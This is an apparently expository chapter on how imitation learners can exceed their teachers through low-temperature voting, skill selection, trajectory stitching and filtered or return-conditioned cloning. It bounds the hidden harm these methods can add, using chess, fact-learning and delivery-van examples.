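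These models predict the judge's average rating. Averaging is sensible for numbers on a scale, but it can be disastrous for actions. If half the drivers steer left around a stopped lorry and half steer right, a learner that takes the average steering angle drives straight into the lorry. No driver does that, so the average lies outside the teachers' support and the likelihood-ratio bound no longer applies. A learner that takes the most common action goes left or right, as the drivers do.

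### Low temperature as a vote

Zhang and colleagues prove when taking the commonest action beats the best teacher. Their Proposition 1 is the result, already met, that an exact copy never beats the best of k experts who label every kind of situation equally often. If f̂ is the copy, fᵢ is expert i and R is the average reward over the test situations, then

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

By Proposition 2, if always giving the learner's most likely answer beats the best expert, then so does sampling at any low enough temperature, and the converse also holds. Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote among the experts, though the winning answer doesn't need a majority, only a higher average probability than any other answer.

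The paper's temperature formula applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves, so a temperature of 1 turns a 50/30/20 split into roughly 39/32/29, whereas the usual formula leaves it unchanged. Both formulas approach the same vote as the temperature falls, so the difference doesn't affect Proposition 2.

Proposition 3 shows that one teacher is enough. The teacher picks an answer at random with probability ρ and otherwise gives the best one. Suppose a chess player with ρ = 0.9 faces a position with 30 possible moves, only one of which is best. The player finds the best move 13% of the time and plays each of the others 3% of the time. A learner that always plays the teacher's most common move would find the best move every time, although the teacher misses it 87% of the time.

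Proposition 4 deals with several teachers who are each perfect in their own area and guess everywhere else. With five such players and 30 possible moves, the best move gets about 23% of the pool's probability in every area, and each other move gets less than 3%. The four who guess scatter their guesses across the moves, so they don't outvote the one who knows the area. The vote is perfect again, and it beats every teacher as long as the test covers at least two areas.

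Teachers can also cancel out each other's habits. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two experts who are both usually wrong, but in different ways. Suppose one driver brakes too early 55% of the time, another brakes too late 55% of the time, and both otherwise brake at the right moment. A low-temperature copy of either driver would always be wrong. But in their pooled data, the drivers brake at the right moment 45% of the time and make each mistake only 27.5% of the time, so a low-temperature copy of both is always right.

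All these cases rely on errors that are random or point in different directions. Whether real teachers err like this is an empirical question.

### Learning from weak chess players

Zhang and colleagues studied this in chess. They took about a billion human games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023 and trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the text of the games one character at a time. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. They did not give the models the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board.

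The researchers measured each model's strength by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program whose lower levels play roughly as well as club players. They had first calibrated those levels against other bots on Lichess. They tried temperatures from 0.001, where the model almost always picks the most likely character, up to 1.5.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. Even 1450 is a large improvement, since a player with that rating scores about 93% against a 1000 player under the standard rating formula. At high temperatures neither model exceeded its cap, as Proposition 1 would suggest.

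Some of the gain from low temperature may come from reducing the models' own copying errors rather than the teachers' mistakes. The models could produce illegal moves, for example, and a model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal one in five attempts. Low temperature reduces both kinds of error, and the ratings don't separate the two effects. But removing copying errors alone could only bring a model up to the level of its pool of players, so it can't explain a rating 450 points above the best player in the data.

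The researchers also studied where the gain came from. They took 100 games that the model with the weakest teachers had played at temperature 0.001, and sampled 100 alternatives to each of its moves at temperature 1. They used Stockfish to estimate how the choice of move affected the model's chance of winning.

| Temperature | Chance of winning | Agrees with Stockfish's best move | Move is in Stockfish's top five |
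|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain at the lowest temperature was 2.15 percentage points per move, but in some positions it was more than five. Zhang and colleagues conclude that low temperature helps mainly by making a large difference in relatively few positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably for a while and then blundering at a key moment. Even so, the model's move differed from Stockfish's first choice 70% of the time. The model blundered less often, but Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that they offer no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

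The third model, capped at 1500, did not exceed its teachers. Zhang and colleagues think its data were not diverse enough. A 1000 player may be much like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same may not be true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. To check, they measured how varied the players' moves were in roughly 3,000 common positions for each group. As they expected, variety fell as the cap rose.

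That supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. The measure leaves out most of the middlegame, where almost every position is unique, and varied moves aren't necessarily mistakes. Perhaps a model of this size that plays without seeing the board gets stuck near 1500 whoever its teachers are, which would also explain why the other two models ended up at about the same level. Training larger models on the same games would help to tell these explanations apart.

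A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids some of these problems. Five artificial experts each used a distorted version of the correct rule to sort points into ten classes. The learner beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. This confirms that disagreement among teachers matters, at least where the errors are random by design.

### A hundred teachers who are usually wrong

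Abreu and colleagues tested voting on facts instead of moves. They took a large network of facts and gave everything in it a fictional name, so that a language model couldn't already know the answers. Then they created artificial experts and randomly chose what each one believed about each fact. An expert's wrong answers were still of the right type, such as another country in place of the correct one. The experts wrote ten million short paragraphs about what they believed, and the researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, on them.

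With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1 it was about as accurate as a single expert. On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts give the true answer, while the other 80 are spread over many false ones.

Abreu and colleagues used the number of experts as a stand-in for how independent the experts' errors are, and accuracy rose as they added experts. With only five such experts, there is just a 26% chance that two or more know a given fact, so the true answer often has no more support than a false one.

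The artificial experts also made their errors independently of one another, which helped the vote but was unrealistic. People read the same books and repeat the same myths. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely independent. They then consider a different way for a learner to exceed its teachers, in which the teachers write mostly about what they know.

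### When the commonest answer is wrong

If 60% of the teachers share a misconception and 40% know the truth, a learner that exactly copies their distribution of answers is right 40% of the time. At temperature zero, the learner always gives the most common answer, so it is never right and does worse than the average teacher. The same happens when only a minority can answer a hard question, for example when a few strong players see a winning sacrifice and everyone else makes the same natural move.

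A common technique with language models is to draw several answers to a question and keep the most frequent one. Drawing more answers makes the most likely answer more likely to win, so it helps only when that answer is right. If the right answer has a probability of 60% and a wrong one has 40%, the vote is right 65% of the time with three samples, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. If the probabilities are swapped, the vote is right 35%, 25% and 2% of the time.

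Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* that drawing more answers in parallel improves a language model's accuracy, but only up to a limit. That fits this arithmetic, although for mathematics they also had the model choose the best solution among those with the winning answer. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that several language models answered reading questions better at low temperature. Neither result shows that a model exceeded the people it learned from.

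A low score can reveal a mistake that the teachers share only if the score measures it, so there is no such warning of hidden loss. For example, all the drivers in a town might usually leave their engines running while they carry parcels to the door. A learner that follows the drivers' majority vote would leave the engine running every time, even when a driver would have switched it off.

### What a vote does to hidden loss

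Temperature changes the likelihood ratio in a simple way. If an action has probability q(a) in the pool and the learner has copied the pool exactly, then at temperature t the ratio is

q(a)^(1/t − 1) / Σ_b q(b)^(1/t)

The denominator is the same for every action, so the most common action always has the largest ratio. That ratio cannexceed 1/p, where p is the action's share of the pool, because no probability can exceed 1. The table shows the ratios for a pool with three common actions and one rare one.

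| Share in the pool | Ratio at temperature 0.8 | Ratio at temperature 0.5 | Ratio at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.08 | 1.32 | 2 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 19.9% | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.23 | 0.003 | 0 |

Suppose the rare action is running a red light. At temperature 0.5, the learner does this about 380 times less often than its teachers, and at temperature zero it never does. Voting therefore removes the harm from rare lapses, even if nobody has thought to measure it, which is a safety advantage over exact copying.

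The overall effect depends on which actions cause the harm. Let p be the share of the time the pool picks its most common action, and let h be the share of the pool's hidden loss that comes from that action. At temperature zero, the learner always picks that action, which multiplies hidden loss by h/p. Hidden loss therefore rises only if h is greater than p. If the pool picks action A half the time, always picking A doubles the loss when A causes all of it, leaves it unchanged when A causes half, and removes it when A causes none.

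Voting should prevent many accidents, because they come from inattention, which is usually a departure from what people normally do. But people tend to notice accidents, and a company that cares about them can add them to the score. Harm that stays hidden for a long time is probably more often part of normal practice, since people have no reason to avoid harm they can't see. So we can't assume that h is small.

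A vote also reduces extremism less reliably than the table might suggest. People who want most of humanity dead are a tiny minority, so a learner that votes should rarely write as they would. But a language model predicts the next word from the text so far, which effectively limits the vote to people likely to have written that text. If it reads like an extremist's manifesto, the most likely continuation is probably more of the same, and low temperature makes that even more likely.

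The worst-case factor also depends on how much the teachers agree in a given situation. It is at most 1.11 when their most common action has a 90% share, but it can reach 10 when that share is only 10%. The guarantee is therefore weakest where teachers disagree most, which is also where voting can correct the most mistakes.

As with quantilizers, the ratios multiply over a sequence, so a series of ten actions, each with a 50% share, becomes 1,024 times as likely. The chess games that Zhang and colleagues analysed lasted about 38 moves on average. If the most common move had a 50% share every time, the learner would be about 275 billion times as likely as its pool to play that exact series of moves. Harms that add up across choices still only double, provided the choices don't change which situations come next.

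The factor can be larger than 1/p when the learner builds its actions out of smaller pieces. The chess models wrote their moves one character at a time. Suppose the pool opens with the pawn moves e4 in 35% of games and d4 in 20%, and with the knight moves Nf3 in 20%, Nc3 in 15% and Nh3 in 10%. The most common move is e4, but the most common first character is N, at 45%. At temperature zero, the model writes N and then completes it as Nf3, the most common knight move. This raises Nf3 from 20% to 100%, a factor of five, whereas a vote over whole moves would raise e4 from 35% to 100%, a factor of 2.9. The same can happen in any language model that chooses one token at a time.

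We can easily calculate the factor in this example because we know the pool, but usually we don't know it. After about move 15, most chess positions in the data are unique, so nobody can count how often the teachers chose each move. The model has to generalise from similar positions, and a designer has to rely on the model's probabilities. If the model's most probable action is one that the teachers would never take, a low temperature turns an occasional copying error into a consistent one, and the teachers' record no longer limits the harm.

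### Precautions that only a minority takes

Voting removes rare precautions as readily as rare mistakes. For example, a driver who passes a loose manhole cover on the delivery route might ring the council 10% of the time and otherwise drive on. At temperature zero, the van would always drive on. This hardly matters for a single trip, because the chance of driving on rises only from 90% to 100%, a factor of 1.11.

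But one call is enough to get the cover fixed. If 50 drivers pass independently, the chance that nobody calls is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If 50 low-temperature vans pass instead, the chance is 100%, so the cover is certain to stay loose. This outcome is 194 times as likely as with the drivers. That factor is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, raised to the 50th power, so it agrees with the bound for sequences. At temperature 0.5, each van still calls 1.2% of the time, but there is a 54% chance that none of the 50 does.

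The drivers' safety record depended on a minority of them, and the company may never have known. Someone who studied only typical behaviour would conclude that drivers ignore manhole covers and that the van copies them faithfully. The same could happen wherever one person's objection or double-check protects everybody, as when one engineer out of ten refuses to approve a faulty design.

A possible remedy is to lower the temperature only where this clearly raises the score, and to copy exactly everywhere else. If most of the gain comes from a small number of situations, as Zhang and colleagues believe it does in chess, the learner would keep most of it. It would also keep any precaution that doesn't lower the score. But ringing the council takes a few minutes, so lowering the temperature there would raise the score of a van judged on time saved.

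## Combining what different teachers know

A vote can't correct a mistake that most teachers share, such as a popular myth about the law. But lawyers know the myth is false, and they write about law more than other people do. If most of the text on the subject comes from them, a learner that copies the text exactly will usually be right. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, and it works without lowering the temperature.

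### Teachers who stick to what they know

Suppose one driver knows the north of a town and takes four minutes to find an address there, but ten minutes in the south. A second driver has the opposite times. Each would average seven minutes over the whole town, but the company gives each driver 80% of the deliveries in the half they know. A learner that imitates the delivery records exactly would average 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 minutes over the whole town, which is faster than either driver.

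Abreu and colleagues prove a condition for this in the case of two teachers, a and b. In a given situation, let r_a and r_b be their average rewards, and let g_a and g_b be their shares of the records. Theorem 2.1 in their paper states that an exact copy can beat both teachers only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where E is the average over the test situations. Roughly, each teacher must supply more of the records where that teacher is better.

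This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Since the shares add up to one, the copy's reward in any situation is

g_a r_a + g_b r_b = (r_a + r_b)/2 + (g_a − g_b)(r_a − r_b)/2

Let R_a and R_b be the teachers' average rewards over all test situations. The better teacher earns (R_a + R_b)/2 + |R_a − R_b|/2. Comparing this with the average of the formula above, the copy beats both teachers exactly when

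E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > |R_a − R_b|

In the example, the drivers' times differ by six minutes and their shares of the deliveries by 0.6, so the left side is 3.6 and the right side is zero. If the northern driver also learns the south and needs only five minutes there, the left side falls to 2.1 and the right side rises to 2.5. The theorem's condition still holds, but the copy averages 4.7 minutes, which is slower than the northern driver's 4.5. The copy would be faster only if each driver made more than about 86% of the deliveries in their own half.

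Abreu and colleagues tested selection on the same kind of fictional facts they had used for voting. Their network had about 25,000 entities, such as people and countries, and 54,500 facts connecting them. They divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each artificial expert different strengths across them, with every expert knowing either 1% or 10% of the facts overall. When experts wrote about an entity, they included each fact with probability αs + (1 − α), where s is the expert's accuracy in the fact's cluster. At α = 1, experts wrote about a subject in proportion to how well they knew it, and at α = 0 they included every fact regardless of how well they knew the subject.

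The researchers trained GPT-2 on a million of these paragraphs. With enough experts, it answered almost every question correctly, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, and its accuracy rose as α increased from 0.8 to 1. It needed many experts partly because at least one of them has to know each fact. If knowledge is spread at random, 100 experts who each know 1% of the facts together miss about 37% of them, while 500 miss less than 1%.

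The experiment doesn't isolate selection, however, because the model always gave its most likely answer, which amounts to taking a vote among the experts. Suppose each expert knows a tenth of the clusters perfectly and is wrong about the rest. At α = 1, everything they write is true. At α = 0.8, they also write down a fifth of their mistakes, so only 36% of their statements are true. An exact copy would therefore be right 36% of the time, compared with 10% for any one expert. The vote raises accuracy further because the false answers are random and rarely agree. If the mistaken experts had all believed the same falsehood about each fact, the vote would have favored the truth only at an α above 0.89. The experiment didn't include such shared misconceptions, although they are the main reason to want selection.

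Selection by exact copying keeps the likelihood ratio to the pool at 1 in every situation, so hidden loss equals the pool's. That loss may still be higher than any one teacher's would be if that teacher handled every situation. Suppose each of the two drivers takes more risks in the half of town they know, injuring one cyclist in 10,000 encounters there and one in 40,000 elsewhere. Either driver would injure one in 16,000 if they served the whole town. The copy injures about one in 11,800, because in each half of town it mostly copies the driver who knows it. The two drivers together already injure cyclists at this rate, so the company can accurately predict the copy's injury rate from its existing record.

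### Answers that no teacher knew

Selection works only if at least one teacher knows the answer. In another experiment by Abreu and colleagues, no teacher did. One expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. Neither expert could answer the question "Who governs the place where Glimmerhold died?", but a learner that had learned both facts might. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Abreu and colleagues call the ability to answer it skill generalisation.

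It isn't obvious why training a model to copy would teach it to combine facts. The explanation they offer is a bias toward simple solutions. The training data include some two-hop questions for which a single expert knew both facts. The model could memorise the answers in a table with one entry for each of the D questions. Alternatively, it could keep a table of the F single facts and look things up twice, at some fixed extra cost κ. The second solution is simpler when

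D > F + κ

A model that adopts it can also answer questions that cut across experts, since the procedure is the same.

Two-hop questions can outnumber the facts they draw on. If three facts lead to a town (such as who was born there) and four lead from it, those seven facts give 12 two-hop questions. But if one expert knows only the first three facts and another knows only the other four, none of the 12 questions can appear in the training data. So individual experts must know enough connected facts for the model to learn how to combine them.

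For the test, each expert knew one cluster and made no mistakes. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters on six million paragraphs of single facts and up to 80,000 two-hop statements. They then asked questions whose two facts came from different clusters:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common entity of the right type | 20% |
| Model trained on all 80,000 two-hop statements | 34% |
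| The same with more varied phrasing | 37% |
| Model that first writes down the intermediate entity | over 60% |

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-hop examples, as expected from the argument. But 80,000 examples is well above the number of facts, 54,500, so unless κ is very large, the model should have learned the general procedure. It still got two-thirds of the questions wrong.

A likely reason is that the model in the argument can use one table twice, which a standard language model can't easily do. A standard model passes its input through a stack of layers once for each token, so if it looks up the first fact in the lower layers, the second has to be available in the layers above. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, using a small eight-layer model trained on invented facts. The model combined two facts reliably only if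 the second had already been the second step in some training question. Otherwise it failed, even though it knew both facts. When the researchers made the model run its input through the same layers twice, it did much better on those questions.

Larger models have similar trouble. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four language models, including GPT-4o, who was married to whom in a fictional saga and where each spouse was born. The models did no better than chance when asked directly for the birthplace of someone's spouse. They succeeded when both facts had appeared in the same document, and often when one came from their original training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that the ability only begins to emerge in models with eight billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

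These limits apply to answers given without written reasoning. Once a model writes down the intermediate step, skill generalisation turns into skill selection, because some teacher knows each step. The models that Balesni and colleagues studied answered well when they could write the step down. Written steps also make it easier for people to monitor how a model combines knowledge.

A combination can be harmful even if its parts are not. Suppose one driver knows that a customer is away until Friday, and another knows where the customer hides the spare key. Neither fact alone is much use to a burglar, but a model that has learned both could be. A driver might have told a colleague either fact, but no driver ever answered a question that needed both, so there are no records to compare with the model's answer and no likelihood ratio to calculate.

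### Joining parts of different journeys

Learners can also combine actions from different teachers. Suppose one teacher always does X twice and another always does Y twice. A learner that remembers its first action can copy them perfectly, doing XX half the time and YY half the time. A learner without memory learns only that teachers choose X half the time at each step. If the second step looks the same whichever action came first, it produces XX, XY, YX and YY each a quarter of the time.

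Half of its sequences are therefore ones no teacher produced. Their likelihood ratio is infinite, so the bound on hidden loss no longer holds. According to Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, the pool picks a teacher at the start and keeps to that teacher, whereas the memoryless copy in effect picks a new one at every step.

This happens in practice too. In *Diffusion Forcing*, Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues (2024) trained a planner on paths that ran from each corner of a square to the opposite corner, forming a cross. The planner reproduced these paths when it had its full memory, but without memory it joined the first half of one path to the second half of another, producing V-shaped paths that were not in the data.

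Joining parts of different trajectories (recorded runs) in this way is called stitching. It doesn't by itself raise the average score. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that, under mild conditions, a memoryless copy can visit every situation and take every action there as often as the pool does. So if the score adds up step by step, the copy has the same average score as the pool. Even if XY is the best combination, the learner does YX just as often, so the gain and the loss cancel.

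To benefit from stitching, a learner needs a way to choose good combinations, and one way is to tell it where to go. In goal-conditioned cloning, the learner sees a situation from a recorded trip and a place the teacher reached later in that trip, and learns to predict the teacher's action. Afterwards, a user can ask for a destination that no teacher reached from the learner's starting point.

A learner may still fail to combine what its teachers know. In an example by Ghugare and colleagues, one teacher travels from place 1 through 3 to 4, and another from 2 through 3 to 5. A memoryless copy without goals, when started at 2, ends up at 4 half the time. But a goal-conditioned learner has never seen start 2 paired with goal 4, so its training doesn't determine what it does when given that pair. More data from the same teachers can't help, because neither ever goes from 2 to 4.

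Ghugare and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes. Each teacher kept to one region, with a small overlap between regions, and the learner had to travel from one region to another. Two established methods struggled, including Decision Transformer, a sequence model that predicts actions from the recent history. Ten times as much data hardly helped, and neither did extra layers. Earlier studies had reported better results, but Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the supposedly new trips in a popular benchmark were already in its training data.

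Some apparent stitching was also luck. In a tiny maze, Decision Transformer made the new trip in three of ten training runs. In those three, it had learned to ignore the goal, and the action it always took from the starting point happened to be right. When the researchers changed the data so that ignoring the goal no longer worked, all ten runs failed.

Changing the training examples did help. If a recorded trip ended near a point that another trip passed through, the researchers sometimes replaced the first trip's goal with a place the other trip reached later. This improved both methods on five of the six main maze tasks. The technique requires a way to tell which situations are close together, which is easy on a map but harder with camera images.

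Later work has found other ways to make cloning stitch. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, trained the learner to predict upcoming situations as well as actions. Places that are a short trip apart then look similar to it, so it can head for a distant goal by first heading for somewhere on the way. The recorded trips covered at most four maze cells, and the test trips were longer:

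| Simulated robot and maze | Plain goal-conditioned cloning | With the extra prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, medium | 45% | 58% |
| Four-legged, large | 3% | 19% |
| Humanoid, medium | 29% | 51% |
| Humanoid, large | 6% | 13% |

Even plain cloning reached many goals in the medium mazes, so these results don't show that supervised learners can't stitch. But in a still larger maze, no method reached the most distant goals.

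Stitching also depends on the learner's design. In *What Do You Need for Diverse Trajectory Stitching in Diffusion Planning?*, Clark and Shkurti (2025) studied planners that generate a whole route at once and learn only by cloning. They found that, to stitch, these planners must treat a stretch of route the same way wherever it comes in the plan, and each part of the plan must depend mainly on the parts near it. Memory seems to matter for a similar reason. In *Elastic Decision Transformer*, Wu, Wang and Hamaya (2023) improved stitching by giving the model a shorter history when the trip so far had gone badly, so that it was freer to switch to a better trip. A recent overview, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still lists stitching as the central limitation of the original Decision Transformer.

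### When new combinations do harm

Suppose two drivers park on a hill. One puts the handbrake on and leaves the van in neutral. The other leaves the handbrake off and the van in gear. Both vans stay put. A learner that has no memory and can't see the handbrake mixes the two habits:

| Handbrake | Gearbox | Drivers | Learner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Neutral | 50% | 25% | Van stays put |
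| Off | In gear | 50% | 25% | Van stays put |
| On | In gear | 0% | 25% | Van stays put |
| Off | Neutral | 0% | 25% | Van rolls away |

The likelihood ratio is infinite for both new combinations, even though one is safer than anything the drivers do and the other is disastrous. Novelty alone isn't much of a warning either, because it is so common. With two teachers and ten steps like these, 99.8% of a memoryless learner's sequences are new. Most paragraphs that a language model writes are also new in this sense.

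The theorem by Laroche and colleagues implies that an exact memoryless copy has the same expected hidden loss as the pool if hidden loss adds up step by step and each step's loss depends only on the action and what the learner can see at the time. New combinations are then harmless on average, however many there are. For example, if the van had a sensor on the handbrake, it would never roll away under the learner's control, because the drivers always left it in gear when the handbrake was off. The danger comes from earlier events that still affect the hidden loss but that the learner can no longer see. Since nobody has specified the hidden loss, we usually can't be sure that there are no such events.

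Memory reduces this danger. If we treat the last three steps as part of the current situation, the same theorem implies that the learner reproduces every run of four steps as often as the pool does. Any harm that depends on at most four consecutive steps is therefore as common in the learner's behavior as in the pool's. But a learner with a longer memory can switch from one teacher to another only where their recent histories look alike, so it stitches together fewer useful combinations as well as fewer harmful ones.

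If only XY reaches the goal, a successful learner does XY every time, four times as often as the memoryless copy. If the hidden loss adds up over visible steps, the copy's expected loss equals the pool's. We can then apply the likelihood-ratio bound to the copy instead of the teachers, so the goal-directed learner's loss is at most four times the pool's. The factor doubles with each further choice. We can therefore bound the harm from a route that no teacher took, but only if the loss adds up in this way.

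Even then, the learner has to join routes that connect. *Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* reports that planners that combine several short-range models can average incompatible options, as the learner that drove into the stopped lorry did, and produce plans that can't be carried out.

The joined route may also pass through situations that no teacher encountered. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, call stitching open when this is likely and closed when the learner can stay in familiar situations. They studied reinforcement learners rather than clones, but the distinction applies to both. In one of their tasks, the learner practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of a board and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. It could leave some boxes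 halfway while it delivered others, creating an arrangement that had never occurred during training. Performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew.

As a precaution, *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) links two recorded pieces of robot data only after verifying that the robot can get from one to the other. This prevents impossible links, but a possible link can still be harmful. For example, a driver can easily release a van's handbrake and then shift into neutral, but on a hill the van could roll away.

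## Copying only the best results

A learner that can aim for a place can also aim for a result. Most collections of records contain both good and bad work, and if someone has scored the records, a learner can copy only the good work. This is still supervised learning, because the learner only predicts recorded actions. But the scores now influence what the learner does, unlike in plain cloning.

### Keeping the successes

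The simplest method is filtered behavioural cloning: throw away every record below a certain score and clone the rest. Let P(selected) be the share of the teacher's actions that the filter keeps, and P(selected | a) the share it keeps when the teacher takes action a. By Bayes' rule, an exact copy of the remaining records takes action a with probability

L(a) = T(a) × P(selected | a) / P(selected) ≤ T(a) / P(selected)

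So the likelihood ratio is at most 1/P(selected), the same limit as for a quantilizer. In the first town, keeping the fastest 80% of encounters gives exactly the 0.8-quantilizer, so the limit is 1.25.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, show how much a filter can achieve. In one task, a simulated agent walks through three rooms and succeeds if it picks up a key in the first and reaches a door in the last. Random movement succeeds 3.1% of the time. A plain clone trained on 10,000 random runs succeeded 1.6% of the time, but a clone trained only on the successful runs succeeded 95.1% of the time, although no teacher had done the task on purpose. The filter kept about one run in 32, so an exact copy of the filtered runs could make any run at most 32 times as likely as under random movement. The success rate rose 31-fold, so some runs must have become at least 31 times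 as likely, close to that limit.

The gains are usually smaller. On eight sets of recordings from simulated robots, where an expert scores 100, cloning the best tenth averaged 56.7, compared with 39.5 for cloning everything. Filtering also leaves less data to learn from. On the video game Breakout, where Chen and colleagues had few recordings, a clone of the best tenth scored 28.5, compared with 138.9 for a clone of everything.

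Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out what a learner gains by copying only successes. For a single decision, the relative improvement in the success rate is exactly the variance of the likelihood ratio, and both equal

(standard deviation of the actions' success rates / average success rate)²

where the teacher's own choices supply the weights. If two levers succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the teacher pulls each equally often, copying the successes raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. The method fails by hardly changing anything. For chains of decisions the improvement is at least this large, so an exact copy of the successes never succeeds less often than the teacher.

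Nothing similar protects against hidden loss. In a single decision, hidden loss rises whenever the harmful actions succeed more often than average. But the developer can see what the learner will copy, so if someone thinks of a new kind of harm, they can look for it in the kept records before training starts.

Russo lists several current uses of the method. Developers fine-tune language models on the models' own highest-rated answers or on solutions that turned out to be correct. A 2025 robotics project used an automatic success detector to choose which of a robot's own attempts the robot should learn from.

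### Asking for a high score

A learner can also use the bad records if they are labeled with their scores. Chen and colleagues' Decision Transformer is a sequence model trained to predict the teacher's action at each step of a recorded run, given the situation and the score the teacher went on to earn from that point. After training, a user enters the score they want, and the model takes the action associated with that score in the records. The software subtracts points from the requested score as the model earns them.

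In the task with the key, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, about as often as the filtered clone. On nine sets of robot recordings it averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for a reinforcement learning method trained on the same recordings and less than 50 for plain cloning. On Breakout it scored 267.5, almost twice the score of the clone trained on all the data, probably because it could still learn from the bad games.

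Asking for a score has the same effect as filtering for the runs that reached it, so the factor is again 1/P(selected), but the user now sets this factor with each request. If one run in a thousand reached the requested score, the factor can be 1,000. In the game Seaquest, the model could make some use of requests for scores higher than any in its data. For those requests P(selected) is zero, so the teachers' record no longer provides any guarantee.

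### When the good results were luck

A high score can come from a good decision or from a bad decision and good luck, and the two look the same in the records. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) illustrate the problem in *You Can't Count on Luck* with a small gambling game. One action always earns 1. Another loses 2.5 on average but earns 1 half the time. The third also loses on average and never earns exactly 1. The teacher picks among them at random. Of the runs that earned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took the gamble that can pay 1. A learner asked to earn 1 copies those proportions and loses 0.17 on average.

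More data can't help, because the proportions are correct. When Paster and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on this game, its highest average score for any request was −0.02, though always taking the safe action would earn 1. They also tested it on a version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random. The model won about 60% of games at best, whether it was trained on 5% of the data or all of it.

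This is consistent with Russo's guarantee, because the learner in the gambling game does reach a score of exactly 1 more often than its teacher, 83% of the time instead of 50%. Its average is still poor because the request doesn't account for how much it loses the rest of the time. Russo shows that very high thresholds have the same defect, using an example with a choice of 100 slot machines. One reliably pays about 0.9, and the others pay 0.5 on average but often close to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the good machine passes 92% of the time and a typical bad one 30%. With a threshold of 0.99, the good machine passes 1.5% of the time and a typical bad one 6%, so the filter favours the bad machines.

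Luck also weakens the bound on hidden loss. Suppose a road closure blocks the van's route one day in ten. Every driver finishes on time on other days, but on closure days only 1% do, by driving along the pavement. The company keeps the rounds that finished on time, which is 90.1% of them, so the factor appears to be only 1.11. But every kept round with a closure shows a van on the pavement. The learner will therefore mount the pavement on every closure day, 100 times as often as the drivers did.

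The filter could keep more runs from days without closures, but the learner has to drive on whatever day it gets. P(selected) must therefore be the share of runs that the filter keeps *in the learner's situation*, which here is 1%. Text is simpler because only the model's writing changes, so one factor covers the whole answer to a given prompt. That factor can still range from 1.1 for prompts where 90% of the answers pass to 100 for prompts where 1% do.

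Paster and colleagues fix the gambling problem by grouping runs so that a run's group reveals nothing about luck, then labelling every run with its group's average score. The learner then earned the full 1 in the gambling game and won 81% of games of 2048. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) also tries to separate what the learner controls from what it doesn't. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) concludes that, without such a correction, the approach shows promise mainly where chance plays little part and the teachers are good. These corrections would not stop the van from driving on the pavement, because driving there really does get it to the depot on time.

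### How close this comes to reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning a language model on selected answers looks like imitation, but it also pushes up the success rate, as reinforcement learning does. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make the connection precise with a known inequality. Let R be 1 for a run that passes the filter and 0 for one that fails. The learner's success rate is

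J = Σ L(τ) R(τ) = Σ T(τ) × [L(τ)/T(τ)] × R(τ)

where τ is a whole run. Any positive number x satisfies x ≥ 1 + ln x. Putting the likelihood ratio in place of x gives

J ≥ Σ T(τ) R(τ) ln L(τ) + constant

The constant doesn't depend on the learner. The sum is proportional to the average log-probability that the learner gives to the successful runs, which is what fine-tuning on those runs maximises. So fine-tuning raises a lower bound on the quantity that reinforcement learning would raise directly.

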